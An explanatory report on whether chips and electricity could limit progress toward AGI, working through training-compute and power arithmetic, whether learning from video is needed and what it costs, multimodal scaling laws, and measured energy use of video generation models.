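# Will chips and electricity limit progress toward AGI?

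## How computing power and electricity enter AI progress

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, which are programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters). A computer tunes these parameters by processing huge amounts of text, images and other data. The tuning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on specialised chips that run on electricity. Since the early 2010s, developers have used far more computing power, or *compute*, every year, which is partly why their systems have become far more capable. This raises the question of whether a shortage of chips or electricity could stop that progress.

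Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions differ on whether AGI must do physical tasks or only work at a computer, and on whether it must match an ordinary adult or an expert. As a result, two people can agree on every fact about chips and power plants and still disagree about how far off AGI is.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI takes under any of these definitions. The best-known attempt to estimate it is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits. Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses at the requirement, some of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and estimated that growing compute would reach it around the 2050s. That date now looks about twenty years too late, although Cotra's assumption that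 compute would drive progress has held up well. Even a precisely known limit on compute would not settle whether AGI arrives, because the requirement could be above or below that limit.

### Three uses of compute

Training fits a model's parameters to data, and a training run is one complete round of training. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that recent runs for the most capable ("frontier") models took around 10^26 arithmetic steps. Inference happens after training, when the model computes a reply to a user's question. Ostrovsky's figures imply roughly 10^14 steps for a chatbot reply, so one training run needs as much arithmetic as a trillion replies, or a thousand replies to each of a billion people. Agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, need much more arithmetic than chatbots.

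The remaining use is research, which includes small-scale trial runs, tests of new methods, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with the likely cost of the training runs behind their released models. These final runs made up only about 10% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The sample is small, and the error bars are wide.

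AI developers differ in how much of their compute they use to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's filing to sell shares that at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

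These proportions affect what a shortage would do. A company that receives a tenth fewer chips than planned can limit customers' use or cut experiments instead of shrinking its biggest training run by a tenth. Cutting experiments may well be the more damaging choice, because developers use them to find methods that make later runs more efficient, but the damage would show up only later.

### Counting compute

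The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. (Many writers confusingly use "FLOPS" for both.) Because companies own a mix of chips, analysts express their total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

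Data comes in tokens. A token is a piece of a word, or a small patch of an image or video. With parameters and tokens in hand, a simple rule gives the compute for a training run:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation and adds the other 4.

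Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training data. This rule can be checked against Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. They meant Chinchilla to use the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimates Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

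This approximation leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same input, which was minor for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used but grows as inputs get longer. Many newer models also send each token through only part of the network, and for those models the count should include only the parameters that the token passes through.

Developers keep paying for more compute because it tends to reduce a model's prediction error, or "loss". Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs that relate loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. The loss typically falls along a smooth curve, so that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar, modest percentage reduction in the part of the loss that training can remove.

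Kaplan and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, but small differences in loss have accompanied large differences in ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for the much stronger GPT-4. OpenAI's later models have gone below 0.8, gaining strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity along the way. Because better methods also contributed, these drops do not measure the effect of compute alone.

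Nothing guarantees that the scaling curve will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical fits whose slopes differ from one experimental setting to another. The fits suggest that a developer with less compute than it wanted gets a somewhat worse model, and they show no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

### From compute to electric power

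The same quantities give the electricity supply that a training run needs:

power = training FLOP ÷ (run time × useful FLOP per second per watt)

Dividing the total FLOP by the run time gives the speed at which the cluster of chips has to work. Dividing that speed by the speed per watt gives the power required, in watts.

The last term includes two corrections. First, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so their useful speed is well below the speed on the specification sheet. Large training runs typically achieve 30–40% of the specified speed, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute. Second, the watts include power for the whole building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but EPRI allows about 1,500 watts for each one because the other server parts, the network and the cooling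 also need electricity. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which comes to 2.44 times the power of the chips alone.

A hypothetical training run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP and has to finish in 100 days. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. Each chip in this example has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, runs at 40% of that speed, and draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including all overhead.

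| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 100 days × 86,400 seconds | 8.64 × 10^6 seconds |
| Speed needed | (5 × 10^26) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) | 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Useful speed of one chip | 10^15 × 0.40 | 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second |
| Chips | (5.8 × 10^19) ÷ (4 × 10^14) | about 145,000 |
| Power | 145,000 × 1.4 kW | about 200 megawatts (MW) |
| Energy | 200 MW × 2,400 hours | about 480 gigawatt-hours (GWh) |

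Two hundred megawatts is about a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The 145,000 chips would be about 8% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

One real run of this size is the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on around 100,000 H100-equivalents. A separate Epoch AI estimate gives 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity. Spread over 100,000 chips, those hours come to a little over 100 days, much as in the example. The energy is about a third lower because the two estimates together imply chips running at about 57% of top speed. Perhaps xAI did unusually well, or used a faster number format for part of the work. It is at least as likely that the estimates don't quite fit together, since Epoch AI had to base them on vague public statements.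 The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but its second digit is unreliable.

It also shows that a developer short of power can stretch the run to 200 days, which halves the chips and megawatts needed. There is a limit, though. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last beyond 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later, with better chips and methods, would finish at the same time with a better model. Newer chips also use less power for the same amount of computing. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 kW for an actual H100. Longer runs and better chips are why the power used for frontier training has roughly doubled each year while the compute has roughly quadrupled. But developers may use efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to save power.

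### Power, energy and the difference between a cost and a constraint

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. In the example, doubling the run time halves the power and leaves the energy unchanged.

News stories about AI's electricity use often confuse energy with power, which raise different problems. The 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 equals all the energy, in every form, that about 4,000 Americans use in a year, which is very little for a country the size of the United States. Supplying 150 or 200 MW to a single site, day and night for months, is much harder, because somebody has to build power plants, lines and transformers large enough for the peak.

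Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a large model. Epoch AI estimated that the Grok 4 training run cost $490 million and assumed an electricity price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5–13% of the total. If the price of electricity doubled, the run would cost 5–13% more, and a company already prepared to spend the rest would very probably pay it. Ostrovsky likewise argues that, across the industry, operators who can afford the chips can generally afford the power.

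A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the pace of progress, so that more of the other inputs would not help. If chips sit in storage because a data center has no grid connection, power is the binding constraint, even if electricity is cheap per kilowatt-hour. Chips are the constraint when finished data centers with working power connections stand empty for lack of them. High prices are poor evidence of whether an input is binding, and delays that money cannot shorten are better evidence.

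A company can grow very fast even when computing power is a real constraint. Anthropic said in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

### Stopping, slowing and shaping progress

A limit on chips or power could, in principle, stop progress toward AGI, but this is the hardest outcome to bring about. If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing tomorrow, developers could keep training new models on the existing chips with better methods. Newer models do not always take more training compute; Epoch AI has noted that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. A freeze in the chip stock would block AGI only if AGI required more computing power than the existing chips could deliver and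 better methods could not close the gap.

Slower growth in computing power could delay an advance without preventing it. Suppose some ability requires 100 times the compute of the worked example. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers reach that level in 3.3 years. If it only doubles each year, they need 6.6 years, unless better methods reduce the compute required. Such a slowdown could happen without a dramatic shortage. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier models. The leading developers can therefore presumably keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. After that, the whole buildout would have to speed up to maintain their pace. Annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI thinks accelerating from there would require dramatic changes in the economy.

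A limit on chips or electricity could also change who leads and what they build without much changing the overall pace. Electricity would constrain some countries more than others. Epoch AI projects in its guide that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Among companies, Epoch AI observes that developers with few chips have a strong reason to gamble on methods that save compute, while developers with many can run the large experiments that show which methods work at scale. It isn't obvious which advantage matters more. A chip shortage could also affect products. A company that can't serve everyone might release a smaller model that needs less compute, or shelve a video generator to free its chips for a coding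 assistant.

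## Does training on video and images need more computing power than text?

The compute needed to train on video depends on how much of the data developers feed to the model. A few seconds of raw video hold more data than a long book, but developers have a lot of choice about how much of it to use. This weakens one argument that chips or electricity will limit AGI. According to that argument, AGI will have to learn how the physical world works by watching it, as children do, and because video takes far more compute than text, this will require more chips and power than developers can get.

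### Does AGI need video at all?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of learning from video. He wants AI systems to have a *world model*. Brown University (2026) reports that he means a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A machine could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun thinks such systems will have to learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data that developers of language models tend to ignore. He is arguing for new methods, not making a claim about chips and power.

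His main piece of evidence is a comparison of bytes, which Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, records. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends the brain about a million bytes per second, one for each fiber in the optic nerve. Multiplying this out gives

2 eyes × 10^6 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that text. (The Decoder puts the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second, which would give ten times as many bytes. Two megabytes is the rate that fits LeCun's total.)

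The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun's own proposed method, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel and discards detail that no model could guess. If most of the detail can be discarded, the 10^14 bytes contain much less than 10^14 bytes of useful information. Vision also isn't essential to general intelligence, since people who are blind from birth develop it. But they still have touch and hearing, so their example leaves open whether text is enough.

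Existing models' performance with a body is more direct evidence. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which the firm Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

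Other tests show a similar split. The earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robotics models, although it paused for seconds at a time between movements, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise handling, where the specialised models did better. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

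These models take in images as well as text, and their developers don't publish the proportions, so the results can't show how far text alone would go. They do suggest that a model can learn a good deal about what to do in a physical setting without anything close to the amount of visual input a child gets growing up, but this doesn't extend to fast, precise movement.

More video may not fix the movement problem, though. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a group called Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. Better control software raised its successes from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. Robots can also learn dexterous skills from fairly small datasets. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter using vision alone, although a roboticist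 interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* had expected both tasks to require force sensors. In this kind of training, a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings. At a few minutes each, the recordings total perhaps tens of hours of video.

The claim that AGI needs training on video looks weak if AGI means doing any job that a person can do at a computer, but it could still be true if AGI must also do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

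### How a video becomes tokens

If AGI does need video, the compute required for training depends on how many tokens the video turns into, and the number of tokens per second of video is not fixed.

Meta's video generator Movie Gen, for example, produces clips of up to 16 seconds at 16 frames per second, or 256 frames (*Movie Gen*, 2024). At 768 by 768 pixels, with three color values per pixel, a raw clip of that length consists of about 453 million numbers.

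An encoder, a separate neural network, first compresses the clip by shrinking its height, width and number of frames by a factor of eight each. The compressed form, called a *latent*, is a grid of 32 × 96 × 96 positions with 16 numbers at each, or about 4.7 million numbers. A matching decoder can turn the latent back into pixels, with some loss of detail.

The model then groups neighboring positions into patches of two by two, and each patch becomes one token:

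32 × (96 ÷ 2) × (96 ÷ 2) = 73,728 tokens

A generator needs this much detail because it has to draw every frame. A model that only has to follow what is happening can use much less. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sampled its training videos at one frame per second and shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. If a model cuts each of these frames into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, as *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) did with still images, it gets 256 tokens per frame. The 16-second clip then comes to 4,096 tokens, one eighteenth of Movie Gen's count.

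If somebody talks throughout the clip at an ordinary 150 words per minute, they say 40 words. That is about 53 tokens of text.

The compute differs by even more than the token counts do, because of attention, the step that relates tokens to one another and that the 6 FLOP rule leaves out. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. For each pair, each layer of the network does about 4 FLOP per unit of the model's width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. Half of this goes on scoring how relevant one token is to the other, and half on mixing in its content. Training triples the work, as it does for the rest of the network:

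attention compute (FLOP) ≈ 12 × layers × width × tokens²

Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144. The table shows how much compute a model of that size would need for one training pass over the clip in each of its three forms. Parameter compute follows the 6 FLOP rule.

| Form of the clip | Tokens | Parameter compute (FLOP) | Attention compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
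| Full detail, as in Movie Gen | 73,728 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^16 |
| One small frame per second | 4,096 | 7.4 × 10^14 | 5.9 × 10^13 | 8.0 × 10^14 |
| Spoken words only | 53 | 9.5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 9.5 × 10^12 |

The full-detail clip takes about 3,400 times as much compute as its words, and one frame per second takes about 84 times as much. Attention accounts for more than half of the compute at full detail and a negligible share for the words. It also makes compute grow faster than clip length, so a one-minute clip at the same detail, which is 3.75 times as long, would need about ten times the compute.

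As a rough check, a formula in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives 14.25 FLOP per parameter per token for an input of Movie Gen's length and width, while the table implies 14.7. Long texts have the same problem, but language models reduce it by relating each token only to earlier ones, which roughly halves the attention work, and by doing most of their training on shorter inputs. Movie Gen's developers used most of their compute on the longest inputs.

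The 16,000 hours of video that LeCun's child sees in four years is about 15 billion tokens at one frame per second, or about 265 billion at Movie Gen's level of detail. The hypothetical training run in the previous section used 41 trillion tokens, so even the larger figure would add less than 1% to its data.

Machines learn less than children do from the same amount of video. Movie Gen trained on roughly 100 million clips lasting 4 to 16 seconds each, or about 110,000 to 440,000 hours. That is 7 to 28 times a four-year-old's waking hours, yet Movie Gen doesn't have a four-year-old's grasp of the world. LeCun would blame the method. He told The Decoder that attempts to learn physics by predicting pixels have been failing for 20 years. If he is right, machines need a better way of learning from video, and buying more chips for the old method would be a poor substitute.

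### The same lesson in pixels and in symbols

Comparing a clip with its transcript is slightly biased against video, because the transcript leaves out most of what happens on screen. A fairer test would compare the computing power a model needs to learn the same thing from video and from text.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, using a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. They gave a video model a picture of the solved cube and a list of nine turns, and it had to generate a video of the turns. The camera showed three of the six faces, so the model had to keep track of stickers that went out of sight and returned. The frame after a turn counted as correct only if all 12 visible stickers had the right color.

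Their largest model, with a billion parameters, got 83.7% of these frames right after training on about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Guo and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 2.8 million parameters, to predict the sticker colors directly as symbols. The better of these was right 99.86% of the time after 20 turns, and its training took about 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP. The video model therefore used nearly 8,000 times as much compute to do worse at an easier version of the task. (The figure for the symbols leaves out a ready-made language model that encoded the list of turns.)

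Much of the video model's training went into learning appearances. A mid-sized version could draw a convincing cube early in training, but in one example it needed 17 times as much compute before it first showed all the stickers correctly after four turns.

This is the best evidence that video is an inefficient way to learn, but it has an obvious weakness as a guide to AGI. A Rubik's Cube has a perfect notation, whereas nobody has a compact notation for how a wet plate slips or how a cucumber gives under a knife, so the more efficient symbolic training isn't available for those tasks. Combining video with symbolic information may be the practical answer where such information exists. When Guo and colleagues gave a small video model extra training signals about the state of the cube, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3% on the same number of videos.

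### Scaling laws for different kinds of data

Visual learning may also improve less with extra compute than language learning does. If so, the gap between them would widen as models grew, and a compute requirement that seems manageable today could become prohibitive.

Early work gave no sign of a basic difference between text and other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained the same kind of network on images, video, image-text pairs and mathematics problems. In every case the loss fell along a smooth curve, as it had for text. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied models that learn two kinds of data at once, in seven pairings such as speech with text and images with code. In their fitted equations, the two kinds of data compete for the model's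 capacity but also help each other. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this benefit is a constant in the equations, so they predict that it outweighs the competition once model size and data pass a threshold.

Shukor and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran a much larger study in 2025. They trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters on mixtures of captioned images, web pages with pictures, and plain text. Averaged over the three, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%, the same as Kaplan and colleagues had found for text alone. The loss fell by 13% on image captions and by 9% on plain text. On this evidence, images are no harder to scale than text. But the models only produced text, and learning to describe pictures is much easier than learning to predict what a scene will look like next.

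Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, did train models to predict images, and found a real difference. They trained models of many sizes at several fixed compute budgets to find the best split between model size and data. The exponents in the table describe how model size and data should each grow with compute. For example, if the exponent for data is 0.63, the best split uses about 4.3 times the data when compute increases tenfold.

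| Study | What the model learned to predict | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Text, from text and images | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Yin and colleagues | Video | 0.41 | about 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues, standard models | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues, standard models | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
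| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |

For standard models, training on images works best with a smaller model and more data than training on text, which complicates using one model for both. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of visual data to text data would have to be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at one billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. They write that training a trillion-parameter model on the ideal amount of visual data would take more compute and data than developers currently use for language.

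The exponents behind the 51 describe how to divide a given computing budget, not how large a budget vision needs to become useful. A developer can also give vision less than its ideal share and accept somewhat worse images. The gap is smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Applying the same formula to their exponents gives a ratio of about 10 instead of 51 for a thousandfold increase in active parameters. Most of that improvement comes from text needing more data in these models, so it makes the two kinds of data easier to combine without reducing the computing power images need.

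The curves also may not hold at large scale. Yin and colleagues derived their law from models with at most 260 million parameters, though it predicted the loss of two larger models, with up to 1.07 billion parameters, to within 0.15%. The experiments of Tong and colleagues went up to about 10^21 FLOP. For text, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports using tests of up to 10^22 FLOP to forecast the performance of a far larger model, extrapolating over four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimating the result. None of these visual studies includes a check on that scale.

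A lower loss may not mean a more capable video model. At one point in the cube experiments, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than one with 70 million parameters but got under 4% of the frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Guo and colleagues extrapolated how much compute 98% accuracy would take, but called the numbers illustrative because they depended so heavily on the choice of data points.

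Training on text and images together may save some compute. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained models on 50 billion visual tokens and between zero and 200 billion text tokens. Every increase in text improved the models' understanding of images, and text also improved the images they generated. The extra text required extra compute, but a developer who is training on trillions of words anyway gets the benefit without using more compute for text.

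There is less evidence that training on images or video improves a model's performance on text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared training on real images with training on blank padding in their place, and the loss on text differed by an average of 0.006%. Tong and colleagues likewise found that adding raw video left a model's performance on ordinary web text about the same or slightly better. These results suggest that video doesn't harm a language model, but they give little sign that it makes one more intelligent, although small differences in loss on web text are not a very sensitive test of that.

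### What video models have actually used

Movie Gen's developers published enough detail to estimate its total training compute. They trained it in stages, from small images to large clips. For each stage, the estimate below multiplies the number of samples by the tokens per sample and the compute per token, including attention.

| Stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
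| Images, 256 pixels wide | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.1 × 10^24 |
| Clips, 256 pixels wide | 395 million | 8,192 | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| Clips, 768 pixels wide | 74 million | 73,728 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | about 3 × 10^24 |

This estimate is probably a little high, because some clips were shorter than 16 seconds and some samples in the later stages were single images. The 6,144 H100 chips that Meta used, running at 40% of their top speed, would complete the computation in about 15 days.

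Three-quarters of the compute went to the large clips, which made up only 3% of the samples. Video takes a lot of compute per example, but the total was modest compared with language model training runs.

| Training run | Data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cube model of Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Video | 2.7 × 10^20 |
| Largest scaling test of Yin and colleagues, 2024 | Video | 5.9 × 10^20 |
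| Largest scaling tests of Tong and colleagues, 2026 | Text, images and video | about 10^21 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | Text | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| *Movie Gen*, 2024 | Images and video | about 3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Mostly text | about 5 × 10^26 |

Movie Gen used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla and less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. That is 16 times as many chips as Movie Gen used, and each is faster.

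Movie Gen is two years old, and newer video models may well have used more compute. But a model trained with ten times as much compute as Movie Gen would still have used only about 6% as much as Grok 4. Part of the reason is surely commercial, since developers have used most of their chips for products with more customers. Video has not driven the demand for training compute so far, though a good world model might still need a lot of it.

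A developer could change that by training a frontier model on a great deal of video. The hypothetical run in the previous section had 2 trillion parameters and used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A million hours of video, sampled at one small frame per second, would add about 0.9 trillion tokens and raise the compute by 2%. At Movie Gen's level of detail, the same video would add 17 trillion tokens and raise the compute by at least 40%, not counting attention. A hundred million hours at one frame per second would more than triple the run's compute.

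The computing power needed to train on video depends largely on how much detail a model needs, which remains unsettled. A cup that falls off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a model that gets one frame per second may receive one picture of a cup on a table and another of broken pieces. Those frames are enough to learn that cups break, but not how to catch one. Robots will need more frames per second, at least for the parts of a task where things move quickly. Methods like JEPA might let models learn from those extra frames without the computing power needed to generate every pixel.

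If learning from video raised the compute needed for AGI tenfold, compute growing fourfold a year would make up the difference in about 20 months. A much longer delay would require a far larger multiple or slower growth in compute.

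## The energy cost of generating an image or a video clip

A developer trains a video model once, but the model uses electricity for every clip it generates. Five seconds of video can take from a few watt-hours to several hundred, while an ordinary chatbot reply takes less than one. If people generate enough clips, video services could take chips and power away from research.

### How diffusion generates a clip

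Most image and video generators use *diffusion*. The model starts with random noise in the compressed latent form described in the previous section. A neural network repeatedly makes the whole latent slightly less noisy, usually in 20 to 60 steps. A decoder then turns the result into the pixels of a picture or clip.

Each repetition is a denoising step, and the network processes every token of the clip at every step. Many models run the network twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two outputs so that the result follows the prompt more closely. A language model, by contrast, writes its reply one token at a time and stores its intermediate results, so each token goes through the network only about once.

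Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out the arithmetic for WAN2.1-1.3B, a small open video model from Alibaba. The number of tokens depends on the size of the clip in frames and pixels:

tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1280 pixels comes to about 76,500 tokens. The model takes 50 steps with two passes each, so it processes all of those tokens 100 times. Their formulas give about 1.83 × 10^15 FLOP per pass, or 1.83 × 10^17 FLOP for the clip. An H100 chip running at 46% of its top speed performs 4.51 × 10^14 FLOP per second and draws about 700 watts:

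(1.83 × 10^17) ÷ (4.51 × 10^14) ≈ 406 seconds

406 seconds × 700 watts ≈ 284,000 joules ≈ 79 Wh

The chip actually took 410 seconds and used 78.8 Wh. (The match is a little flattering, because Delavande and colleagues chose the 46% to fit their own measurements.)

Attention between pairs of tokens accounts for about 84% of this arithmetic. Doubling the number of frames therefore multiplies the energy by about 3.7, while doubling the steps only doubles it.

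### What researchers have measured

Delavande and colleagues measured the energy use of seven open models on a single H100, generating one clip at a time at each model's default settings. They gave every model 50 prompts and averaged five runs per prompt after two warm-up runs. Software measured the power used by the H100 and the CPU and estimated the power used by memory. The totals exclude cooling and the building's other energy use.

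| Model | Steps | Frame size (pixels) | Clip length (seconds) | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 512 × 704 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 6.1 | 25 |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 480 × 848 | 2.8 | 52 |
| WAN2.1-1.3B | 50 | 720 × 1280 | 5.4 | 90 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 50 | 720 × 1280 | 5.4 | 415 |

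The clip that used the most energy took nearly 3,000 times as much as the one that used the least. Model size explains only part of this. The larger WAN model has about 11 times the parameters of the smaller one and used 4.6 times the energy for a clip of the same size. AnimateDiff took very few steps, and its clip had about an eighteenth as many pixels as WAN's. LTX-Video's clip took 40 steps and had more than half as many pixels as the smaller WAN model's, but it used only 4% of the energy, presumably because LTX-Video compresses video into far fewer tokens. Delavande and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the clips, so their results can't show how much energy a good clip needs.

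In tests that varied one setting at a time on the smaller WAN model, energy use grew roughly with the square of the number of pixels or frames, and in direct proportion to the number of denoising steps. Predictions from the study's formulas differed from the measured energy by an average of about 12% when resolution varied, 7% when video length varied and 2% when the number of steps varied.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran these models more like a company would. They used production software, processed several requests at once, and reported the most efficient setting they found for each model on Nvidia's newer B200 chip. Generating a video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules (7.2 to 322 Wh), counting only the energy used by the AI chips. Images took roughly 10 to 100 times less.

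The highest figure is for HunyuanVideo, which generated 129 frames at 720p and used about four times as much energy as WAN2.1-14B. WAN2.1-14B therefore used about 80 Wh, much less than the 360 Wh of chip energy that Delavande and colleagues measured for the same model. Most of the difference probably comes from the smaller frames in the newer test, which were 480 by 832 pixels and had 43% as many pixels as those in the earlier test. If energy use rises with the square of the pixel count, the smaller frames would need 19% as much energy, close to the actual ratio of 22%.

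Image models also use more energy when they take more steps. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 steps instead of 28.

When Chung and colleagues held the H100 chip and the newer B200 to the same speed requirement, the B200 typically used 35% less energy to generate text but only 4% less to generate video.

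### Clips, images and chatbot replies

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word prompt. This includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so comparing it with the chip energy of a video would understate the video's relative energy use. Chung and colleagues measured chip energy alone and found an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for a conversational reply and 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) for a reply to a hard science question, for which the models reasoned at length.

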